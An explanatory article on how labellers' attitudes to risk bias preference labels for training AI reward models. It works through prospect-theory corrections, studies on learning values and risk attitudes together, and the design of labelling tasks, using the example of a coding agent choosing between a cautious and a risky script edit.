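Showing a labeller the outcome can distort her judgement if she thinks she is rating the decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked students to rate other people's decisions under uncertainty, such as a doctor's decision to operate. The students rated the decision higher when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both cases.

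A labeller who sees a risky edit fail may call it a bad edit even if it had a 99% chance of working. But giving the broken script a low value isn't a bias, because she is supposed to judge the script. Developers should ask her how useful the script is now, not whether the agent made a good choice. They could also hide which edit produced the script, so that she doesn't mark it down because she disapproves of the risk.

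In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate what might happen after a user follows a chatbot's advice, and show labellers the consequences before collecting their ratings. Someone might like a confident product recommendation at first but rate it poorly after learning that the product lacks a feature they need. The rating then depends less on the person's ability to foresee the problem.

Simulated consequences suit the two-step approach if labellers assign a value to each simulated script instead of picking the better of two. The average value over many simulations of the risky edit will then approach the correct value of 80.

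Rare disasters are harder to capture this way, because a few simulations may not include any. If an edit might erase the user's files, developers could instead show the labeller that result once, record the value she gives it, and multiply that value by its probability, which they estimate from many more automated runs.

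## Can attitude to risk be estimated and subtracted afterwards?

Developers often have old answers from labellers they can no longer question. They can still estimate how far attitude to risk shifted each answer and recalculate the value without that shift. They can take the size of the shift from earlier experiments, or use a program to estimate both the shift and the values from the labels.

### Correcting a standard gamble

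Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed a correction of the first kind in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. They use prospect theory to infer the value behind a person's answer, then use expected utility to make the decision with that value.

For the script, set the worse script at 0 and the full repair at 1, and call the value of the partial repair u. Let p be the chance of a full repair that the labeller names in a standard gamble. If she treats the partial repair as already hers, the risky edit offers a gain of 1 − u with chance p and a loss of u with chance 1 − p. Under prospect theory, she is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

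w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting curves for gains and losses, and λ is loss aversion. Solving for u gives:

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p))

If someone takes the odds at face value and has a λ of 1, the formula returns p, as expected utility would. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 medians, a labeller who values the partial repair at 65 and thinks of it as hers would demand a chance of about 90%. Putting 90% into the formula gives 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17), or 0.65, which recovers her value.

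Certainty equivalents need a different formula. In this method, the gamble stays fixed and the person names a sure result that they consider equally good. Bleichrodt and colleagues assumed that people then judge every result as a gain from the worst one, so loss aversion has no effect and the formula is u = w⁺(p).

They tested the two formulas in an experiment that included both kinds of question. Under expected utility, the two kinds gave systematically different values. Correcting the values using the 1992 medians removed the systematic difference. They still recommend the formulas only as a second choice, when nobody can go through the inconsistent answers with the person who gave them.

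### The reference point changes the result

Suppose a developer finds an old standard gamble in which the labeller answered 85%. The table shows the corrected value of the partial repair for three possible reference points. The first column of values uses the 1992 medians, and the second uses the medians that Bleichrodt and colleagues later fitted to students' answers about 24 years in a health state. All six values are calculated, not experimental results.

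| What the labeller compares the results with | 1992 medians | Health medians |
|---|---|---|
| The partial repair | 57 | 67 |
| The worse script | 65 | 78 |
| The full repair | 78 | 80 |

With the 1992 medians, correcting for probability weighting alone gives 65, and correcting for loss aversion as well gives 57. Which correction is right depends on the starting point the labeller had in mind, and we can't tell that from her answer of 85%.

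If a developer guesses her starting point wrongly, the correction can turn an overly cautious agent into one that takes too many risks. If she compared everything with a worse script, her true value for the partial repair is 65, but a developer who assumes she started from the partial repair will record 57. An agent trained on that figure would give up the partial repair to attempt an edit with a 60% chance of success, even though the edit is worth only 60 on average.

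For questions like these, Bleichrodt and colleagues follow a conjecture that people use the fixed option as their reference point while they adjust the other. In a standard gamble, the fixed option is the sure result. Several experiments support the conjecture, but people may not always react to losses this way. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, found that most of the undergraduates and MBA students who faced real losses behaved as if they judged the net payment and ignored that part of it was described as a loss. Subtracting loss aversion from such a person's answer would make it less accurate.

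In *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) defend loss aversion against studies in which it seemed to vanish when little money was at stake. They argue that the way those studies measured it may mix it up with other parts of prospect theory, such as probability weighting. Even if they are right about people in general, a developer still needs to know how strongly loss aversion affected a particular labeller's answer.

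The differences between people are large. In the health experiment, the middle half of the students' estimates of λ typically covered a range of about 1.5. If that range ran from 1.25 to 2.75, and the other parameters stayed at their medians, the same 85% would be corrected to between 76% and 59%, depending on the student. Corrections based on medians may therefore work for a group's average answer but be badly wrong for many of its members.

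The correction also assumes that prospect theory describes the labeller's caution. A labeller who weights probabilities correctly, but whose dislike of gambling adds 20 points to every answer, would answer 85% for a result worth 65 and 30% for a result worth 10. Correcting the second answer for the 1992 weighting curve raises it from 30 to 32, which is further from the true value of 10.

### Do corrected answers agree with each other?

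The later health experiment is a harder test than the one in 2001 because it used five kinds of question. The table shows the effect of the corrections on the median answers about 24 years in state A, using the same scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

| What the student adjusted | No correction | 1992 medians | Medians fitted to these students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of full health, against sure years in state A (standard gamble) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
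| Sure years in state A, against a gamble | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Healthy years in the gamble, against sure years in state A | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Chance of full health, against a 35% chance of state A (lottery equivalent) | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Healthy years at a 35% chance, against a 35% chance of state A | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

These corrected values were calculated by putting the median answers into the formulas, so they only approximate the results of analysing each student separately. They assume that the reference point was the sure years in the first and third questions and death in the other three. The last column also allows for later years being worth less than earlier ones, as the fitted model does.

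With the 1992 medians, four of the five questions give values between 0.40 and 0.47, but the correction raises the fifth, the lottery equivalent, from 0.49 to 0.70. The total spread is therefore almost as wide as before. Under the 1992 curve, people greatly overweight chances between 10% and 20%, where most answers to the lottery-equivalent question fell, but Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that their students hardly overweighted those chances.

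Their statistical tests showed much the same pattern. With the 1992 values, between four and seven of the ten possible pairs of questions still gave significantly different results, compared with six to nine without any correction.

They also tried models in which people dislike gambling itself, including the one that Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker proposed. These models correctly predict that questions with a sure option produce higher values, and that the two questions without a sure option agree if every year of life counts equally. But prospect theory fitted the full set of answers better. That gives developers some reason to try a prospect-theory correction first, at least when they have many people's answers to several kinds of question.

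Agreement between questions is weaker evidence than it looks, because several corrected answers could share the same error. Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for utility to check them against. The best available substitute is a judgement that involves no gamble. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) derived people's values for money from choices between gambles and separately asked them to judge how strongly they preferred one amount to another. When the researchers used prospect theory to analyse the gambles, the two sets of values did not differ systematically.

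Besides supporting the correction, this result suggests that much of people's attitude to risk is separate from the values they place on results, as Dyer and Sarin proposed, so a correction has stable values to recover. But the experiment concerned money, which is easier to judge in equal steps than a half-working script, and each person's two scales could still have differed even though there was no systematic difference.

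### Learning the values and the attitude together

Developers can estimate the parameters from the labellers' own choices instead of borrowing those estimated from students. Robotics researchers first used this approach to predict what people would do, rather than to find out what they value.

In an early study, *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would bring a $500 ticket, and stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), the time allowed for the decision, and how people learned the odds. For example, participants read in some questions that the chance was 5%, and in others that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars that accelerated.

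More people stopped than accelerated in every condition, even when the light rarely turned red and accelerating was the better choice on average. A model based on cumulative prospect theory predicted their decisions more accurately than one in which people maximise expected reward with some random error. In a second study, people stacked cups beside a robot arm. They finished more efficiently, and preferred the robot, when it anticipated that they would choose cautiously and kept out of their way.

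Kwon and colleagues could detect the drivers' caution because the fines fixed the value of each result. If people only make random errors around expected reward, at most half of them will choose the worse option, so a majority for that option is a clear sign that this model of their choices is wrong. This check doesn't work for a reward model, which must also learn what the results are worth. It can fit the majority's choice by giving the cautious option a higher value, and people's caution is then mistaken for part of that value.

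Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, tried to estimate people's values and their attitude to risk at the same time. They simulated two people leaving a room by different doors without colliding, each unsure what the other would do. From 100 pairs of simulated walks, they estimated how much each person valued the squares of the room, how many steps ahead each reasoned about the other, and γ, the parameter that bends the weighting curve.

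The estimated values had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a method that assumed risk neutrality. Some of this advantage was unrelated to risk, because the simpler method also ignored the limits on how far people reasoned about each other. The task was also fairly easy, because all rewards were positive, so there was no loss aversion to account for, and γ was the only risk parameter the program had to find.

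Tung and colleagues' simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians comes closer to preference labelling. The robot could take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers described each run by five features, including the distance to the nearest pedestrian and the number of collisions. One learner assumed expected utility and estimated a weight for each feature. The other estimated these weights together with the parameters of prospect theory, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to link the resulting values to simulated users' choices.

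The prospect-theory learner did slightly worse with users who followed expected utility, because it needed data to estimate parameters that made no difference for them. It did better with risk-sensitive users, both in a group based on the 1992 medians and in a more extreme group with λ = 3 and γ = 0.5.

These results are promising, but the experiment didn't test the subtraction. Its scoring counted the simulated users' caution as part of what they wanted. To remove that caution, developers would have to keep the estimated feature weights, discard the risk parameters and choose actions by expected utility. The simulated users' choices also came from the same theory that the better learner assumed. A real labeller with a fixed dislike of gambling would fit neither learner.

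### What uncertain decisions can reveal

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that choices with known results can fail to reveal exactly what developers want to know about people's values. They study inverse decision theory, which uses a person's yes-or-no decisions to infer how bad they consider each kind of mistake.

Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who doesn't need it and 1 − c the cost of missing a real heart attack. A doctor who minimises the expected cost treats a patient when:

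chance of a heart attack ≥ c

If a doctor's c is 0.2, she treats every patient whose chance of having a heart attack is at least 20%. An observer who knows each patient's chance can find c by seeing where her decisions switch. With perfect tests, every doctor would treat exactly the patients who are having heart attacks, regardless of the doctor's c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c in that case.

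The same method works for the script. If the labeller tries the risky edit and it fails, she loses the 65 points she would have got from the partial repair. If she avoids the edit when it would have worked, she loses 35. She should try it when its chance of success is at least 65 / (65 + 35), or 65%. Her switching point equals the value of the partial repair, so inverse decision theory amounts to a standard gamble spread over many ordinary decisions.

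Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions are enough:

number of decisions ≥ ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

Here ε is the largest error we will accept, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and d measures how common cases are near the switching point. If the edits' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, d is 1, and finding the switching point to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 74 decisions. If cases near the switching point are only a tenth as common, it takes about 740.

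This efficiency depends on the labeller following expected utility, as Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge. They leave prospect theory to future work, but we can calculate its effect. A labeller who values the partial repair at 65 and follows the 1992 weighting curve switches at 85%. Someone using the method would conclude that she considers a failed edit 5.7 times as bad as a missed full repair (85/15), when she considers it only 1.9 times as bad (65/35). More decisions would make the estimate of 85% more precise without moving it towards 65%.

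Nothing in her decisions would reveal the error, because an unbiased labeller who valued the partial repair at 85 would make the same ones.

The method can also correct for some other mistakes. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, an observer who knows this can calculate the chance of a heart attack from those two measurements and find her switching point on that scale. Under stronger conditions, the observer can recover c without knowing which information she ignored, although this takes many more decisions. Developers could similarly allow for a labeller who reads an agent's summary and skips the test results, but they would need a different correction for one who reads everything and then misweights the odds.

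### Many explanations fit one gamble

This is an identification problem, meaning that different explanations predict the same data, so collecting more of that data cannot show which is right. In the earlier example with noisy labels, 70% of labellers chose the sure partial repair over an edit with an 80% chance of success. With β at 0.05, the partial repair must lead by about 17 points, but that lead could arise in many ways.

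The table shows three of them, with the share of imaginary labellers that each predicts will choose the partial repair as the edit's chance of success changes.

| Explanation | 80% chance | 20% chance | 95% chance | Certain success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial repair worth 97, neutral attitude to risk | 70% | 98% | 52% | 46% |
| Partial repair worth 78, 1992 weighting curve | 70% | 93% | 48% | 25% |
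| Partial repair worth 65, gamble cost of 32 | 70% | 98% | 52% | 15% |

Even a million more labels for the edit with an 80% chance would not distinguish the three explanations. Distinguishing them requires varying the probabilities while keeping the results the same. At a 20% chance, for example, the weighting curve predicts a noticeably smaller majority for the partial repair than the other two explanations do.

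The first and third explanations still make the same predictions at every chance below 100%, because adding 32 points to the partial repair has the same effect as taking 32 points off every gamble that labellers compare with it. Their predictions differ only when the full repair is certain too, or when the partial repair is also part of a gamble, as in a lottery equivalent.

The last column is less useful than it looks because it relies on the Bradley-Terry model of people's mistakes. In practice, almost every labeller would probably choose a sure full repair over a sure partial one, whatever the difference in value between them. The program would then have to change its estimate of β, and its estimates of value and attitude to risk would change too.

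Adding new results doesn't help by itself, since each one adds another unknown value. Tung and colleagues reduced this problem by describing all results with the same five features, so that a collision carried the same weight in every scene while its probability varied. Ordinary chatbot labels rarely have this structure, because each request has its own possible answers and the labeller seldom sees a probability.

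Even a well-designed set of gambles can't fully remove the problem. Laidlaw and Russell note that, in general, observers can't learn the preferences of someone who makes systematic mistakes, because different combinations of preferences and mistakes can produce the same choices. In an extreme case, a labeller might value a broken script most and a full repair least, but always choose the opposite of what she wants. Her labels would match an ordinary labeller's in every comparison, and a program that fitted them perfectly could still infer the reverse of her values.

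Nobody would believe that explanation, but we reject it because of what we already know about people, not because of the labels. Prospect theory makes a more detailed assumption of the same kind, that people's mistakes come only from a reference point, loss aversion and a probability weighting curve. The evidence for it comes mostly from choices about money and health, so an estimate of a labeller's attitude to a risky code edit depends on how well those findings apply to code.

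## How should a labelling task for uncertain outputs be set up?

Correcting old labels means guessing what each labeller had in mind. Developers collecting new labels can avoid much of that guesswork by asking labellers to value only known results and by taking the probabilities from tests.

There appears to be no published experiment in which people labelled the same AI outputs both with the gamble shown and with it hidden, although a short search could easily miss one. The case for this procedure therefore depends on evidence about its parts.

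### Two ways to ask about the script

A typical comparison might read:

> The agent can make one of two edits. Edit A will partly repair the script. Edit B has an 80% chance of repairing it completely, but could break it. Which edit is better?

Only Edit B comes with odds and a warning, and the labeller doesn't learn why its result is uncertain or where the 80% comes from. She also has to decide whether "better" refers to the likely result or to how wise it is to try the edit. Her answer reflects both how much she values a partial repair and how she reacts to the way the choice is presented.

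A better question shows her a finished script, with two others beside it as fixed anchors:

> The agent has finished, and none of these scripts will change again. Script L has a new fault and scores 0. Script R does everything the user asked for and scores 100. How useful is the script below to the user as it stands? If you can't tell, choose "cannot judge".

The labeller judges only the result, without seeing the odds or knowing which edit produced the script. Developers should also not tell her that her answer will teach the agent how to behave. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would shape a learning system.

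Her answer of 65 is useful only if each point on the scale stands for the same amount of improvement. A second question can test this roughly: "Which is the bigger improvement, from Script L to this script or from this script to Script R?" Someone who answered 65 should choose the first. If many labellers choose the second, the developers need another way to value sure results, such as prices or waiting times.

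### From test runs to a score

Developers can list the possible results and estimate their chances by running the risky edit on copies of similar scripts. Suppose 40 of 50 runs fully repair the script and 10 leave it worse. The estimated chance of success is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Since the partial repair is worth 65, the risky edit needs more than a 65% chance of success to be the better choice, and the whole interval is above that. With 16 successes in 20 runs, the interval would be 58% to 92%, which includes 65%, so the runs wouldn't show which edit is better.

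Developers may not be able to test a factual answer by running it. They then need calibrated forecasts, meaning that claims given an 80% chance turn out to be true about 80% of the time. They should check the calibration on the kind of question the labellers will see.

The last step is to combine the chances and values. The risky edit scores 80 and the cautious edit 65, and a reward model can learn the 15-point difference instead of only which edit won. If the labellers' average for the partial repair could plausibly be from 60 to 70, that range overlaps with the risky edit's 67 to 89. In that case, the developers could run more tests or leave the pair out of training.

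Some runs will end in ways that nobody listed. If this happens in 5% of runs, and 80% of the rest succeed, the risky edit is worth 76 if every unlisted result is as bad as a worse script and 81 if every one is as good as a full repair. Both values are higher than the cautious edit's. If 20% of runs end in unlisted results, the range widens to between 64 and 84, and the cautious edit might be better. Open-ended tasks, such as giving career advice, may have too many possible results for this calculation to be worthwhile.

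### Results that can't be undone

An edit that erases the user's files does not fit on this scale. If the labeller can't go below 0, she has to score erased files the same as a script with a new fault. If she can go below 0, the answer depends on a number that nobody can measure well. Suppose the risky edit has an 80% chance of a full repair, a 19% chance of leaving the script worse and a 1% chance of erasing the files. The edit scores 75 and wins if erased files are worth −500, but it scores 30 and loses if they are worth −5,000.

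Developers can instead handle such results with a separate rule. For example, the rule could require the agent to copy the files before it edits anything, and to ask the user for permission if it can't. Once a copy exists, a failed edit wastes a few minutes of the user's time, so developers can put it back on the ordinary list of results.

The rule should be narrow, because almost any action has a tiny chance of causing permanent harm. A rule against every such chance would make the agent as overcautious as the labels did. It is safer to name specific actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments.

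### When the labeller has to see the gamble

Sometimes labellers must judge a plan before anyone knows how it will turn out. In that case, both options should be gambles, as in a lottery equivalent, and the wording should treat them alike:

> The agent can't test either edit because the script needs data that only the user has. On 100 similar scripts, Edit A partly repaired 50 and made the other 50 worse. Edit B fully repaired 35 and made the other 65 worse. Which edit should the agent make?

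People mark down offers with unexplained features, so the first sentence explains why the result is uncertain. Counts out of 100 make the offer harder to misread. A labeller who values the partial repair at 65 should choose Edit B, because its expected value of 35 is slightly higher than Edit A's 32.5. If she values the partial repair at 75, she should choose Edit A.

Developers can find the point at which she switches by changing the 35 from one question to the next. They should repeat this with a higher chance of the partial repair, such as 90%, to detect uneven probability weighting.

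### Can a question change how people label?

All of this assumes that labellers judge what the question asks about. To test whether researchers can influence this, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed people pairs of short paths taken by a delivery van on a grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a point or two for most other moves. Participants learned the scoring first, so the researchers could calculate which path each of three rules favoured:

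- **Points collected:** the score earned during the path.
- **Quality of decisions:** how far the van's choices fell short of the best available ones.
- **Change in expected return:** the points collected, plus the expected score from the end of the path if the van then did as well as possible, minus the same expectation at the start.

The script example shows how the last two rules differ. Before any edit, the risky edit is the best choice, with an expected value of 80. The change in expected return is 100 − 80, or +20, if the risky edit succeeds, and 0 − 80, or −80, if it fails. For the cautious edit, it is always 65 − 80, or −15. A labeller who judges by this change therefore prefers the risky edit when it succeeds and the cautious edit when the risky one fails, while a labeller who judges the decisions prefers the risky edit in both cases.

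The researchers tried displaying the relevant numbers, training people to apply a rule, and changing only the question. The table shows how often people's labels matched the intended rule, compared with a control group.

| What changed | Target rule | People (changed, control) | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Points collected | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
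| Numbers on screen | Quality of decisions | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points collected | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Quality of decisions | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Points collected | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Quality of decisions | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Points collected | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Quality of decisions | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
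| Question, with chance involved | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question, with chance involved | Quality of decisions | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect even though nobody told participants to use them. However, developers who could display an output's true score wouldn't need labels, so training is more practical. People trained to judge by points collected carried the habit over to a new game about a spaceship, but those trained to judge decisions did not. The second group also found it harder to stay focused, with an average difficulty of 2.4 out of 7 compared with 1.2 for the first.

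Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised agreement with the points rule by about 10 percentage points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" made no clear difference.

The final experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge by change in expected return, but its only statistically significant effect was to make the labels fit the rule about decisions better. Wording can therefore push people towards a rule the developers didn't intend, so developers need to test it before relying on it.

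The only question that clearly worked is also the closest to asking how useful a script is "as it stands now". But the groups were very small, and the researchers discarded data from 33 of the 60 people in the first question experiment, mostly for failing checks of understanding or attention. Participants also judged games with known scores rather than AI outputs, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they did not address risk aversion.

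Labels can match a rule more closely and still produce a worse reward model. People trained to judge paths by points collected followed that rule more often, but the scores learned from their labels led to good behaviour less often than those learned from the control group's labels. They had compared too few paths in which the van reached its destination early. Adding 50 artificial labels for such comparisons improved the results. Similarly, a good question about the script would not help if labellers never saw a partial repair.

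### Labellers who contradict themselves

People can give unstable answers even to a well-designed question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels don't reflect a settled preference. In one dataset, the same person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

In another dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues found 281 cases in which someone rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, and in 16.7% of them the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, so some gaps may reflect differences that mattered to the labellers.

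The cheapest check is to repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents a label, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeller, so at a 5% rate each person must label 300 to 400 items before the result is very informative about that individual. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels shift with a labeller's state during the work, which is a reason to spread the repeats across sessions.

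Developers can also test two wordings with the same meaning. They could tell half the labellers that the risky edit "works on 80 of every 100 scripts" and the other half that it "fails on 20 of every 100". If the two groups' answers differ, the wording is influencing the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeats and paired wordings together cost 15% to 25% of the labelling budget, although their worked example comes to only 7% to 10%.

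Neither check can show that a label measures how much someone values the outcomes. A labeller who dislikes every gamble will reject the risky edit each time she sees it, however the developers describe it, so she will pass both checks.

Removing inconsistent labellers can also change the values in the data. In the harm dataset, the more consistent half of labellers gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. The researchers counted people as consistent if their ratings varied little among requests on the same theme. Someone who rates almost all of those requests very high would pass easily, so this filter may keep strict labellers as well as careful ones.

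They also recommend a "cannot judge" option, though they didn't test it. It lets labellers avoid inventing an answer, and frequent use suggests that an item or its instructions are unclear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered a similar option, "can't tell". In their first training experiment, the control group chose it for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 3 for people trained to judge by points collected and 9 for those trained to judge decisions.

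Developers shouldn't simply discard these answers. If labellers choose "cannot judge" mainly for ambitious edits, the remaining labels will mostly describe cautious ones.

### Measuring the distortion with two groups

Developers can test how much a visible gamble distorts their labels by randomly dividing labellers into two groups. The first group sees each proposed edit with its chance of success and rates the proposal from 0 to 100. The second group rates only finished scripts, and the developers combine those ratings with the chances of success. Using different people stops labellers from adjusting one answer to match the other.

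The figures in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| | Rating of the proposed edit | Value calculated from results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious edit | 66 | 65 | +1 |
| Risky edit | 60 | 80 | −20 |

The cautious edit carries no risk, so its gap shows whether the two groups use the scale in the same way. Here they nearly do, which leaves a distortion of 21 points against the risky edit. If each group had 100 people and the ratings were independent with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about ±8.5 points, before allowing for uncertainty about the 80%.

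Attitude to risk doesn't explain all of those 21 points. The first group may not believe the stated odds, so the developers should ask what chance of success people had in mind. If the average answer is 65%, doubt about the odds explains 15 of the 21 points, and attitude to risk explains at most 6. The first group may also have thought of something missing from the list of results, such as the time a user would spend checking a risky edit. In that case, the list is at fault and the developers should correct it.

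Because the gap describes a group, it is more useful for deciding where ordinary labels are good enough than for correcting each person's labels. If the gap is close to zero for small formatting changes but large for database edits, the developers can keep using simple comparisons for formatting and use the longer procedure only for database edits.

### Costs, and whose values count

An ordinary label requires one choice between two proposals. The script also needs only one rating, because the anchors already have values, but the labeller must read three scripts first. An output with six possible results would need four ratings. Testing will probably take more resources than labelling, since running each of 1,000 risky edits 50 times means 50,000 runs. Developers can skip the calculation when one edit can only match or improve on the other.

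They can also reuse success rates for groups of similar tasks, but this makes it easier to apply the wrong rate.

The procedure also gives developers a lot of influence over the answer, because they choose which results to list, what counts as a full repair and which harms fall under the separate rule. If the list covers only whether the script runs, a labeller who cares about readable code can't record that. Training can also influence the answer, by leading labellers to follow a rule they only partly accept. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group to judge by points collected and another to judge decisions. About 75% of the labels in both groups matched the rule taught, although the first group's agreement with its rule averaged only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the second.

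*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three roles for labellers, who can extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence about facts, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. The paper recommends splitting a labelling task into parts and choosing the right role for each, which can help decide who should answer which question.

Test runs are better evidence of the script's chance of success than a labeller's guess. Before anyone assigns values, labellers should be able to add results that the developers left out. Users, or people who can speak for them, should decide how much a partial repair is worth. The user or the developers can then openly set the attitude to risk.
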